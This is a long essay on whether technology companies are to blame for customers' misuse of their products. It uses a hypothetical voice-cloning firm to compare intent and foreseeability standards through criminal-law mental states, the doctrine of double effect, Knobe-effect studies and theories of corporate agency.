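# Intent and foreseeable harm as standards for judging technology companies when others misuse their products

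## What exactly is being judged when a company's product is misused?

People use cars to flee crimes, telephones to make threats, and software to commit fraud. Hardly anyone doubts that these users are to blame for the harm they do, but people disagree about whether the company that made or supplied the product is also to blame. The company usually replies that it never intended the harm.

Whether a company is to blame when others misuse its product depends on the standard of blame. Under the intent standard, the company is to blame only if it intended the misuse. Under the foreseeability standard, it is to blame if it foresaw the misuse, or reasonably should have, and did not take reasonable care to prevent it. Choosing between these standards is a moral question. The law is a useful source of distinctions because courts and legislatures have long had to draw the same lines, but a court's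 verdict doesn't always match the blame someone deserves.

### The voice-cloning firm

Suppose a firm sells voice-cloning software, which uses a recording of someone speaking to produce new speech in the same voice. Nearly all of its 2 million customers use it for things like narration and audio editing. But each year 40 of them, or one in 50,000, use it to impersonate a victim's relative, and they steal about $50,000 each, or $2 million in total.

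Real thieves do this. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a California mother who heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing on the phone, followed a caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter was at work the whole time. The invented losses are on the high side. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, such "distress scams" cost victims just over $5 million in 2025, though the true total is probably much larger.

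Makers of voice-cloning software can make it harder to misuse. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025), from the American consumer group Consumer Reports, examined six products and found that four of the companies had not taken basic steps against unauthorized cloning. According to Arshad, customers of those four only had to tick a box attesting that they had the legal right to clone the voice. The other two companies had made cloning without consent harder.

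The three main parties are the maker (the firm), the user (here, the thief) and the victim who loses the money. The thief also wrongs the relative whose voice he copies, and the 1,999,960 honest customers would bear part of the burden of any new check.

### Misuse and harmful design

Public argument about technology companies often mixes complaints about misuse with complaints that a product's own design harms people. If a parent objects that an app keeps a teenager awake at night and that a stranger used it to blackmail the teenager, only the second complaint is about misuse.

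In a 2006 talk summarized in Federwisch's *The Ethics of Product Usage*, the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez distinguished injuries that users do to themselves from injuries they do to others. In the second half of the twentieth century, he said, people began to hold companies responsible when users injured themselves with a product, if the company knew or should have known of the danger and could have prevented it. More recently, they extended this responsibility to injuries that a customer inflicts on a third party with a product that isn't defective. Velasquez gave gun manufacturers and bar owners as examples and called the extension "a very stretched notion of moral responsibility".

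His division by who gets hurt needs a small correction, because a badly made product can also injure strangers. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a leading American case excerpted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a car's wheel collapsed and injured the buyer. The court held that a manufacturer must take care in making a product that will endanger life if made carelessly, and it had in mind other people as well as the purchaser. If the car had hit a pedestrian, it would have injured a third party without anyone misusing it.

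A better test is to imagine that every user means well. The defective wheel would still collapse, but the voice-cloning thefts would not happen, because each requires an intervening agent, someone who freely chooses to use the product to cause harm. The software also works perfectly for the thief, and a more convincing clone makes the fraud more effective. Leaving out a consent check is a design decision, so a complaint about misuse can also be a complaint about design. But unlike a critic of the wheel, a critic of the missing check still has to explain why the company should answer for what the thief chose to do.

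### Three charges against the firm

Someone who blames the voice-cloning firm might mean that the firm caused the harm itself, helped a user cause it, or failed to prevent it.

The first charge is hard to sustain, since the firm did not call the victims or take their savings. Critics press the other two, sometimes together. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asks the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to hold companies to account when they "knowingly facilitate fraud". It also asks state prosecutors to act against voice-cloning firms that "don't do enough to protect consumers". A firm that had no idea what its customers were doing could have done too little to protect consumers without knowingly facilitating fraud.

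Saying that the firm helped accuses it of complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong. Saying that it failed to prevent the thefts implies that it had a duty to prevent them, and that duty has to be argued for. Criminal law limits liability for failing to act. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the *Model Penal Code* (1985) as a template for American criminal law. Under the code, a pure omission is a crime only if the offence expressly covers omissions or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. Parents' obligations to their infant children are the standard example of such a duty.

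The rule covers only an omission "unaccompanied by action", though, and the firm has acted by selling the software. The firm's defenders tend to compare it to a bystander under pressure to police strangers, while its critics see it as closer to a man who digs a pool, charges admission and puts up no fence. If the critics are right, leaving out the consent check is part of how the firm sells the software, and the firm can be at fault without any special duty of rescue.

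### Four meanings of "responsible"

Being responsible for a harm can mean causing it, deserving blame for it, having a duty to repair it or being legally liable for it. A company can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others.

Causal responsibility is the weakest kind of responsibility. The usual legal test, but-for causation, is whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. If a thief could not have fooled his victim without a firm's software, the firm's conduct counts as a cause. If he would have used a rival's product instead, the firm can argue that it made no difference. Meeting the test shows little, since the victim's bank and telephone company may meet it too, and the American Law Institute warns in its explanatory notes that but-for causation is not enough on its own for liability.

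Blaming a company for misuse of its product takes more than showing that the product helped cause the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences (or at least the ability to consider them), and freedom to act otherwise. Arguments about misuse are mostly about the knowledge condition. If a thief forges his way past a firm's careful consent checks and uses its software to steal, the firm may be a cause of the theft without deserving blame for it. A firm that sells its software with no checks and is lucky enough to go a year without thefts has caused no loss, but one can still criticize how it behaved.

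The duty to repair, meaning to compensate victims or put things right, does not have to rest on blame. One could think the firm should refund the stolen $2 million simply because it profits from the trade that made the thefts possible. The refund would cost a dollar per customer per year, and paying it would not be an admission of fault.

A company can be legally liable without being morally to blame, or the reverse. In the talk that Federwisch reports, Velasquez explained that strict liability makes a company answer for some injuries even when it could not have prevented them. He also noted that the public has held clothing and toy companies morally but not legally responsible for how their suppliers treat workers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which people disagreed about whether liability matched blame. An Italian judge convicted three Google executives over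 a video that students had uploaded of themselves assaulting a disabled person. Google had removed the video when the police asked, two months after the upload, but the judge found its precautions inadequate. Critics replied that no platform could realistically approve every upload, while supporters of the verdict thought it wrong to exempt Google from responsibility for damage caused by a profitable business. An appeal court later acquitted the executives, but this did not settle the moral argument.

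### The four levels of fault

The intent and foreseeability standards are both standards of blame, but they require different states of mind. The best-known scale of these states of mind is in the *Model Penal Code*, which had influenced new criminal codes in thirty-four American states by 1984, according to the foreword of the American Law Institute's edition. In the versions of the firm below, the state of mind is that of the managers who make decisions about the product. Whether it also counts as the company's is a separate problem.

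A person acts with *purpose* toward a result when causing it is his "conscious object." The voice-cloning firm would meet this standard if it advertised on criminal forums and took a tenth of every theft. Its managers might bear the victims no ill will, but they would be earning their money through the thefts. Collecting ordinary subscription fees from the 40 thieves would not show purpose, because the firm would collect the same fees if all 40 were honest.

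A person acts with *knowledge* when he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause the result. In this version, the firm has received about 40 complaints a year for five years, and the managers expect about 40 more next year. They would be glad if the thefts stopped, but they change nothing.

*Recklessness* means that a person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. Suppose an engineer warns the firm's managers before launch that thieves have used rival products for fraud and that the firm's own product has no consent check. The managers think she may well be right, but they launch anyway because adding a check would delay the launch by a month.

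A person is *negligent* when they are unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. Here the firm launches in the same way, but nobody there thinks of the risk. The Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care, because it deals with crimes, but ordinary carelessness is often enough for moral blame or civil liability. What people should be aware of also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early programmer who released a self-copying program, a "worm", that spread much faster than he had expected. His surprise was at least an arguable excuse then, but it would not be now. Likewise, *Fortune* has been reporting on cloned relatives' voices since 2023, as Arshad notes, so a voice-cloning firm that launches today can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the misuse.

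Knowledge is hard to define when a firm has very many customers. The chance that any single sale leads to theft is 1 in 50,000, which most people would call remote. Across 2 million sales, if each customer decides independently, the chance of a year with no theft is about four in a billion billion. The managers are therefore practically certain that thefts will happen, but have no idea who will commit them. Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), asks whether "practically certain" means close to 100% or whether, say, 80% would be enough. At the same rate of misuse, a firm reaches an 80% chance of at least one theft a year at about 80,000 customers, and 99% at about 230,000. A firm can thus move from risk to knowledge by growing, without changing its product or its attitude.

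Simons, a legal scholar, doubts that knowledge is always worse than recklessness, or recklessness always worse than negligence. A firm with the best consent checks in the industry may still know that a few thieves will get through, while a negligent competitor has never considered the risk. By that ranking, the first firm has the worse state of mind, but it plainly behaves better. Judging it fairly also requires knowing whether it had a good enough reason to go ahead and whether it did what it reasonably could to prevent misuse.

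### Where the two standards disagree

The best case for the intent standard starts from the idea that people answer for their own projects, and the thefts are the thieves' project. The firm offers a lawful and useful tool to 2 million people and wants none of them to steal, which is also true of companies that make kitchen knives or run telephone networks. Any company with enough customers can be sure that some of them will do harm, so if foreseeing harm were enough for blame, hardly any large manufacturer would escape it. Defenders of this standard can still favour safety regulation or a compensation fund for victims, because they claim only that blame is a serious accusation and should be reserved for those who intend the wrong.

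Defenders of the foreseeability standard start from the firm's control over its product. The firm decides what checks the software has, so it can reduce the thefts in a way that the victims cannot. We blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though he hopes to hit no one, because he cares too little about the people he endangers. A firm that could prevent most of the thefts cheaply and doesn't bother is to blame for the same reason. The "should have foreseen" clause stops a firm from escaping blame by never looking. According to Federwisch, a participant at Velasquez's talk remarked that many companies do avoid asking how far they are responsible for customers' uses, because they would then have to monitor those uses. A firm that takes reasonable care is not to blame for the thefts that remain, so the standard does not make every large manufacturer a wrongdoer.

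If an effective consent check would be cheap, leaving it out falls short of reasonable care, and the verdicts are as follows.

| Version of the firm | Intent standard | Foreseeability standard |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a cut of each theft (purpose) | To blame | To blame |
| Expects 40 thefts and changes nothing (knowledge) | Not to blame | To blame |
| Hears the warning and launches anyway (recklessness) | Not to blame | To blame |
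| Never considers the risk (negligence) | Not to blame | To blame |
| Expects a few thefts despite reasonable care | Not to blame | Not to blame |

A third option is to judge firms by what they know. This standard would blame the firm that expects 40 thefts but not the one that never thought about them. The firm that expects the thefts is also the hardest case for the intent standard, because its managers are as sure of the thefts as the managers who take a cut. To excuse the managers who don't take a cut, one has to hold that it matters morally whether a harm is someone's aim or only a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, for example, holds that a harm may sometimes be permissible as a side effect when it would be wrong as an end or a means.

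## Does it matter morally whether a harm is intended or only foreseen?

The doctrine of double effect grew out of arguments about killing in self-defence, in war and in medicine. Like the voice-cloning firm, the people in these cases say that they knew harm would come but did not aim at it. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters morally, and even those who think it matters have never treated it as a complete defence.

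### From Aquinas to Anscombe

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas believed that a private person may never kill intentionally, which seems to rule out killing an attacker to save one's own life. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, he answered that an act may have two effects, "only one of which is intended". The defender intends to stay alive, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". Aquinas added that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts wrongly, even if his intention is good.

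Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, drew the line more exactly in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A result is *directly* intentional if the prospect of it was part of the person's reason for acting, and *obliquely* intentional if the person saw that it was likely but acted for other reasons. His example was King William II of England, who died on a stag hunt when Sir Walter Tyrrel shot him. If Tyrrel was aiming at the stag but saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, his intention to kill the king was oblique. If he shot the king to rob the body, his intention was direct, even though he wanted the death only as a means. In Bentham's terms, the managers who take a tenth of every theft directly intend the thefts, while the managers who expect 40 thefts and change nothing obliquely intend them.

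Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, proposed in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) to drop the distinction from exact moral and legal discussion. He wanted "intention" to cover every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable, because people can't escape responsibility for a harm they foresaw by saying they didn't want it. He thought it would be absurd to say that a revolutionary who blows up a train to kill an emperor did not intend to kill the other passengers. By this definition, the voice-cloning firm intends the 40 thefts it expects. But the careful firm also intends the few thefts it expects to get past its checks, so we can't use the definition to decide which firm is to blame.

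In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe attacked Sidgwick's proposal that a person intends every result he foresees. She imagined a man who supports a child. It would be wrong for him to stop in order to put pressure on someone, but he might also have to stop because he goes to prison for refusing to do something disgraceful. Under Sidgwick's proposal, he intends to cut off the child in both cases, and he can only weigh the child's loss against the badness of the disgraceful act. Anscombe objected that no act is then off limits, since some alternative may always look worse. She also objected that a person who does something disgraceful can escape blame for the results by claiming not to have foreseen them. She held that people answer for the bad consequences of their bad actions, but not for those of their good ones.

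Her complaint about unforeseen results is a good objection to any standard that looks only at what a company actually foresaw. It has less force against the foreseeability standard, which also covers what the company should have foreseen. Her own rule does not settle the case of the firm, because we would first have to know whether selling the software without a consent check is a bad action. Sidgwick was right that people must answer for harm they foresee, but it does not follow that they intend it. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes being responsible for a harm from intending it.

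### The conditions, and two bombers

Later Catholic writers turned Aquinas's remarks into a list. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, a person may cause a bad effect only if:

1. the act itself is good or at least morally neutral;
2. the person does not will the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect were possible without it;
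3. the bad effect is not what brings about the good effect;
4. the good effect is valuable enough to make up for the bad one.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who foresee that they will harm others must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small. This requirement is stricter than the second half of condition 2.

The standard illustration compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill civilians who live beside it. Suppose each raid will kill 100 civilians and shorten the war by a month. Dropping bombs in a just war is not wrong in itself, so both bombers meet condition 1. The terror bomber fails conditions 2 and 3, because he wants the deaths and they are his means of shortening the war.

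We can check that the strategic bomber passes by using a test from the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke's chapter on double effect in Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). The test is whether the plan would still succeed if, against all expectation, nobody got hurt. The strategic bomber's plan would succeed because the factory would still be destroyed, but the terror bomber's would fail. The strategic bomber must also satisfy condition 4. Destroying the factory might justify 100 deaths, but destroying a store of army boots would not.

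A strategic bomber must also try to reduce the harm to civilians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rules of war require armies to take feasible precautions, to warn civilians of attacks unless circumstances prevent it, and to move civilians in their own territory away from military targets where they can. Philosophers who use the bomber example rarely mention a duty to warn. A strategic bomber could warn civilians and still destroy the factory, but a terror bomber's raid would be pointless if his warning emptied the city.

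In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel (2024) quotes the philosopher Warren Quinn on why it matters so much whether the deaths are a means. Quinn says the doctrine gives each person "some veto power" over attempts to improve the world at his expense. Uniacke makes a similar point with a driver whose brakes have failed. He may swerve away from a group of children even though he will hit a pedestrian, but he may not grab a pedestrian and use him as a human shield. If only the number of people saved mattered, he would be allowed to do either.

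Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine of double effect forbid killing an innocent person as a means in all circumstances. Secular versions tend to be weaker, holding only that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not justify the same harm as a means.

### What the doctrine asks of a firm

The managers who expect 40 thefts next year and change nothing don't want the thefts, and their business would do just as well without them. Selling voice-cloning software is not wrong in itself, and the managers can argue, with some force, that a useful tool for 2 million people is worth more than the $2 million that the thieves steal. But an effective consent check would be cheap, and it would reduce the thefts while keeping nearly all of that benefit. Because the managers make no effort to reduce the harm, their conduct is wrong under the doctrine of double effect, even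 though they never intended any theft.

The intent standard excuses more than double effect does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a misreading of double effect to suppose that a harm is permissible just because nobody intended it. In a traditional example, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve great pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death. (Specialists say that morphine, properly used, rarely does this.) The same doctor may not give a lethal dose for the pain of kidney stones, even though he would not intend that death either.

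A defender of the intent standard could reply that double effect concerns which acts are permissible, whereas the intent standard concerns whom to blame, so the managers may have done wrong without being to blame for it. People can do wrong blamelessly, for instance when someone has deceived or threatened them, but nobody deceived or threatened these managers. They knew about the thefts and could have prevented many of them. Their only excuse is that they did not want anyone to get hurt, and the driver who speeds past a school can say the same.

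Intention still matters under the doctrine because it affects what can justify the harm. A firm that does everything it reasonably can to prevent thefts, but still expects a few, may justify them by the good its software does, while a firm that takes a cut of the thefts may not, even if its software does just as much good. On the secular version, the second firm would at least need a far stronger justification.

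The doctrine leaves a lot to judgement when nobody intends the harm. The Catholic ethicist Peter Cataldo lists five things to consider: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. A defender of the foreseeability standard would want to know the same things about the voice-cloning firm. How much effort a company owes is a separate question.

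### How narrowly can an agent describe its aim?

Double effect works only if we can say what a person's means are, and people can describe their means very narrowly. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber strictly needs the enemy only to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead, so he could say that their actual deaths are not his means. Philippa Foot imagined explorers with dynamite who are trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. She wrote that it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him.

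Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The managers who take a cut could likewise say that they aim only to receive money, and that they would be just as happy if it came from somewhere other than a victim's savings. If we accept this argument, almost nobody ever intends harm, and the intent standard excuses the firms it was meant to condemn.

One reply is that some harms are too close to the chosen means to count as side effects. For example, to blow a man to pieces is to kill him. But it is hard to say what "close" means. It can't mean "certain to follow", because the strategic bomber is also certain that civilians will die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have made several proposals, but no clear solution has emerged.

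Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, rather than whether he intends the harm. If he does involve them in this way, and they come to harm partly as a result, Quinn calls this direct agency. The terror bomber deliberately involves the civilians, so his agency is direct whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead. The strategic bomber has no use for them, so his agency is indirect. Quinn thought direct agency could be justified, but only by a greater benefit than indirect agency requires.

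This works well for the clearest versions of the firm. The managers who take a cut rely on victims to hand over their savings, however their aim is described, while the managers who merely expect thefts have no plans for the victims.

But Quinn's definition also covers some acts that seem innocent. When a surgeon performs a dangerous operation that is a patient's only hope, she deliberately involves him in something risky, and if he dies, the operation harmed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as justified harmful direct agency. The natural explanation is that the operation was for the patient's benefit and he agreed to it. These reasons have little to do with the difference between means and side effects.

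Companies can also fall between Quinn's two categories. Suppose the managers notice a group of suspicious customers, who are in fact thieves, always buying the most expensive subscription, and add features to keep them without asking what they do. The managers intend to keep the thieves as customers but, strictly speaking, intend nothing for the victims, although the thieves could not afford the subscription without stealing from them. I expect readers of Quinn to disagree about whether this is direct agency. Under the foreseeability standard, the managers are at fault either way, because they should have seen what was going on and did nothing to stop it.

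### Does intention affect the act or only the person?

Some philosophers have a more basic objection to double effect. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot ordered to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks whether he may drop the bombs. Thomson thought it would be very odd to reply that he may if he intends to destroy the factory but not if he intends to kill the children. On her view, he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war to judge whether the raid is permissible, and he can't settle the question by examining his own intentions.

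T. M. Scanlon developed this view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argues that a military target can justify a raid that kills civilians, but the wish to terrify people can't. A terror bomber therefore acts wrongly when he has no target that would justify the deaths, and we can explain why without mentioning his intention. Scanlon thinks we mention it because we confuse two uses of a moral principle, deciding what to do and criticizing how somebody decided. A person's intentions show what was wrong with his reasoning. They also affect the *meaning* of his act, which is what it reveals about his attitude to other people. Scanlon sees blame as a response to that meaning.

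Defenders of double effect can reply that an intention is a plan that guides what the pilot does next, not just a thought in his head. The philosopher Michael Bratman noted that a terror bomber will avoid any troop movement that might lead the enemy to evacuate the civilians. A strategic bomber has no reason to avoid it. Similarly, managers who take a cut of the thefts would reject a consent check even if it were free, and would try to win back thieves who left. A regulator can therefore learn something about managers' aims from how they respond to a cheap fix. The evidence is imperfect, because managers who are merely unwilling to make the effort may reject it too.

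I find Thomson's example convincing about rules. If two firms sell identical software to similar customers with the same missing check, it would be strange for a regulator to let only one keep selling it because its managers have purer motives. But the intent and foreseeability standards are about blame, and neither Thomson nor Scanlon denies that intentions matter to blame. Both could agree that the managers who take a cut are worse people than the managers who only expect the thefts.

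On Scanlon's account, managers who don't take a cut can also be to blame. If blame responds to the attitudes that people's conduct reveals, then both contempt for the victims and indifference to them can deserve it. Managers who know that 40 people will lose their savings, and won't install a cheap check, show that they care very little about those people. The same reasoning applies to some managers who never thought about the risk. Whether it applies to all of them depends on why they overlooked it, since an honest oversight may reveal no bad attitude toward anyone.

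### When somebody else does the harm

The bombers kill people themselves, but in the voice-cloning case thieves use the firm's product to take the victims' money. Uniacke asks whether double effect applies when someone else does the harm. Her subject is dual-use research, such as a published experiment that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Uniacke concludes that dual-use cases resemble double effect without being typical examples of it. In a typical example, the harm is certain or very likely, the agent can't avoid it, and it follows directly from the agent's action. A scientist who publishes an experiment often has no idea how likely its misuse is, and the misuse will happen only if somebody else chooses it. Typical examples are also often forced choices, like that of the driver with no brakes. She sets this difference aside because people also apply the doctrine in medicine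 and war, where there may be plenty of time to think. Hähnel gives it more weight and adds that discussions of dual use are more often about collective intentions than individual ones. He still thinks double effect is a helpful guide.

A company with 2 million customers can be practically certain, unlike the scientist, that misuse will happen, and it can avoid much more of the harm than the driver can. Both differences count against the company because, as Uniacke explains, fuller statements of the doctrine give more weight to a certain harm than to a merely probable one, and they require people to avoid the harm if they can get the good effect without it.

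Uniacke sees no reason in principle why the doctrine should not cover harm done by another person. She compares a man who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, although they threaten to torture a hostage unless he does, with a man who takes a job as a bartender. The bartender knows that, however careful he is, he will almost certainly one day serve a customer who then drives drunk and may kill somebody. Both men foresee, but do not intend, harm by someone else. But the first man gives the Gestapo no means of torturing anyone, whereas the bartender supplies the alcohol. Uniacke thinks the dual-use scientist is more like the bartender, and the voice-cloning firm clearly is too.

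From this Uniacke draws the general rule that a person is responsible for harm someone else does if she can reasonably foresee it and gives them the means or opportunity. "Responsible" here means that she must take the harm into account when deciding what to do, and that she bears some blame for it unless she has a justification or an excuse. She also has a duty to try to prevent the harm, stronger than the general duty anyone might have to stop other people's wrongdoing. Uniacke does not say that these are the only conditions under which someone can be responsible.

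Uniacke's rule is very close to the foreseeability standard, since it depends on what a person can *reasonably* foresee and allows for a justification. She reaches it while assuming, for the sake of argument, that the difference between intending and foreseeing matters, but she wonders whether we need double effect to get there. I doubt that we do. The bartender is answerable because he supplies the drink and can see what may happen, and one could accept that without any view about means and side effects. We still need to settle how far the customer's own choice reduces the bartender's share of the blame.

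### What people mean by "intentionally"

So far "intend" has meant "aim at, as an end or a means". Ordinary speakers often use the word differently, as Knobe (2003) showed in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He wants as much profit as he can get, so he orders the programme to start, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that "help" replaces "harm".

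Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. Yet in both stories he foresees the effect and doesn't care about it. Knobe found a similar gap (77% against 30%) when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who knowingly moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across the two experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise.

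So people seem to follow Sidgwick's definition for harms but not for benefits. However, the stories differ from downstream misuse in two ways. The programme does the damage directly, without a customer choosing to cause it, and the chairman says he doesn't care. People might be less likely to use the word "intentionally" about managers who regret what their customers do.

Knobe's finding is unusually solid. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) retested 28 psychological effects, and only about half clearly held up, but Knobe's was stronger than in the original study. On a seven-point scale of intentionality, the 7,982 participants rated the harm 5.3 on average and the help 2.2. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) gave the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even wider gap, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional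 and 7.5% the help.

At least one study failed to replicate the effect. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh tested 16 different scenarios on 416 Iranian students and did not find the pattern in any scenario. Only 26 students read each one, but an effect as large as Knobe's should usually show up in groups of that size. The scenarios may have been too different from the original, or the effect may vary between cultures. The German survey also gives a hint of cultural variation, since first-generation immigrants showed a weaker effect than people without a migration background.

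Researchers disagree much more about what the effect means. Knobe thinks it shows that moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily apply the concept of intentional action. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed instead that people know the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but are reluctant to say so because it would sound like excusing him. If that is right, the effect should disappear once people have another way to blame him. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported that it did. People in their study tended to agree with the statement that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserves blame.

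Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people had called the harm intentional only because they had no other way to condemn it. They asked 67 people to rank four statements covering every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not, so that participants could blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional. Even so, 52% ranked "intentional and blameworthy" first, and only 21% chose "not intentional but blameworthy". The study is small, but its results count against the suspicion.

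A third possibility is that people sincerely believe the chairman acted intentionally, but believe it because they disapprove of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley. Someone saves a rare wildflower by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill a workman. Many of us would want to say that he intended the death. We would not say this of someone who diverted the trolley in the same way to save five people. If disapproval shapes how we describe the act, we can't then use the description to justify the disapproval, and double effect loses the morally neutral description it needs to start from.

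Likewise, when critics say that a firm "intentionally" allowed fraud, they may be expressing their blame rather than giving a reason for it. The company's reply that it did not intend the fraud may be true in the narrower sense, but most people do not seem to think that this clears it of blame. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues report that in the German survey, the 110 people who said the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7, on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 6.

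## What can a company be said to intend, know or foresee?

The discussion of the voice-cloning case has so far covered only the managers' states of mind. That is enough for a small firm where the same few people make every decision. In a large company, the designers, support desk, lawyers and directors may each know only some of the relevant facts, yet outsiders will still say that "the company knew". Philosophers disagree about whether that can be literally true.

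### Does a company have a mind to judge?

The philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that companies have intentions of their own. He held that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for telling when a decision counts as the company's. Suppose a board votes to enter a new market, and one director wants a bonus while another wants to please the chairman. French thinks these private motives don't matter. Because the vote followed the company's procedure and fits its established policy, in his view the company entered the market for the reason that the policy supplies. Critics replied that people in companies often make decisions in ways that no official chart records.

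Christian List and Philip Pettit made a more general case in *Group Agency* (2011). List gives a shorter version in *Group Responsibility* (2019), which starts by defining an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on those goals based on what it represents. Economists already explain what firms do in these terms. List argues that if our best explanations have to refer to a firm's beliefs and goals, we have at least a provisional reason to think the firm really has them.

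To be responsible for what it does, an agent must also, according to List, be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have the relevant information or "reasonable access" to it, and control its choices. A crowd that stampedes in a freak accident meets none of these conditions. A company can meet all of them if its members organize it properly, and List thinks a company is at least as well placed as any individual to find out the likely effects of its actions.

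List cares about this mainly because the individuals involved in a disaster sometimes seem to bear too little blame for the harm. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank while leaving Zeebrugge, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy from top to bottom, but no court held any individual responsible to a degree that matched the loss. List does not treat this as proof that companies are agents, because it might just be an unfortunate fact about morality that the blame for some terrible events falls short of the harm.

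Velasquez, who called responsibility for customers' misuse "a very stretched notion", thinks only people can be morally responsible. He argues in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that a company's actions are always caused by its individual members, and that we only speak as if companies had intentions. He has held since the 1980s that an act belongs to whoever planned it and carried it out with their own body, and that a company has no mind or body. He also thinks it unjust to punish a company, because the punishment falls on its members, some of whom may be innocent.

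Blaming a company can also protect the employees responsible. In 1984 the chip maker National Semiconductor pleaded guilty in a case over faked tests on chips for the American military. It said it accepted responsibility as a company but refused to name the employees involved.

The two sides agree on more than it seems. List accepts that managers who carry out a decision, directors who authorize it and founders who design the organization may each be to blame for their part. Velasquez can accept "the company is to blame" as shorthand for blaming some of these people. They disagree about cases where the company seems at fault but no individual member does.

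### Three directors

Suppose a three-person board must decide whether to launch the voice-cloning software now or wait until the engineers have built a consent check. The directors agree to delay if misuse is both likely and serious, and otherwise to launch.

| Director | Is misuse likely? | Would it be grave? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Delay |
| B | Yes | No | Launch |
| C | No | Yes | Launch |
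| Majority | Yes | Yes | Launch |

Each director votes consistently, but the board holds by majority that misuse is likely and that it would be grave, and it launches the product anyway. List describes a court with the same structure, in which most judges answer yes to each question that liability depends on, yet no judge thinks the defendant is liable.

The same puzzle can arise when people give numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a delay would cost $500,000. A thinks there is a 60% chance of thefts that would cost victims $2 million. B agrees about the chance but puts the loss at $100,000. C agrees with A about the loss but puts the chance at 2%. Their expected losses are $1.2 million, $60,000 and $40,000, so B and C both think a delay would cost more than it saves. But multiplying the middle estimate of the chance, 60%, by the middle estimate of the loss, $2 million,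 gives $1.2 million, more than twice the cost of the delay.

What did the company know? If we go by the final vote, it did not believe that misuse was both likely and grave, because only A believed that. If we go by the board's majority on each question and then apply its own rule, which List calls the premise-based procedure, the company concluded that misuse was likely and grave and launched regardless. That would be recklessness. (It would not be "knowledge" in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense, which takes practical certainty.)

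Much depends on how the board voted. If it voted on each question separately and recorded the results, the company has two findings on file that, under its own rule, called for a delay. If the directors voted only on the launch, nobody may have noticed that there was a majority on each question. A board that doesn't want such findings on file can avoid voting on the separate questions.

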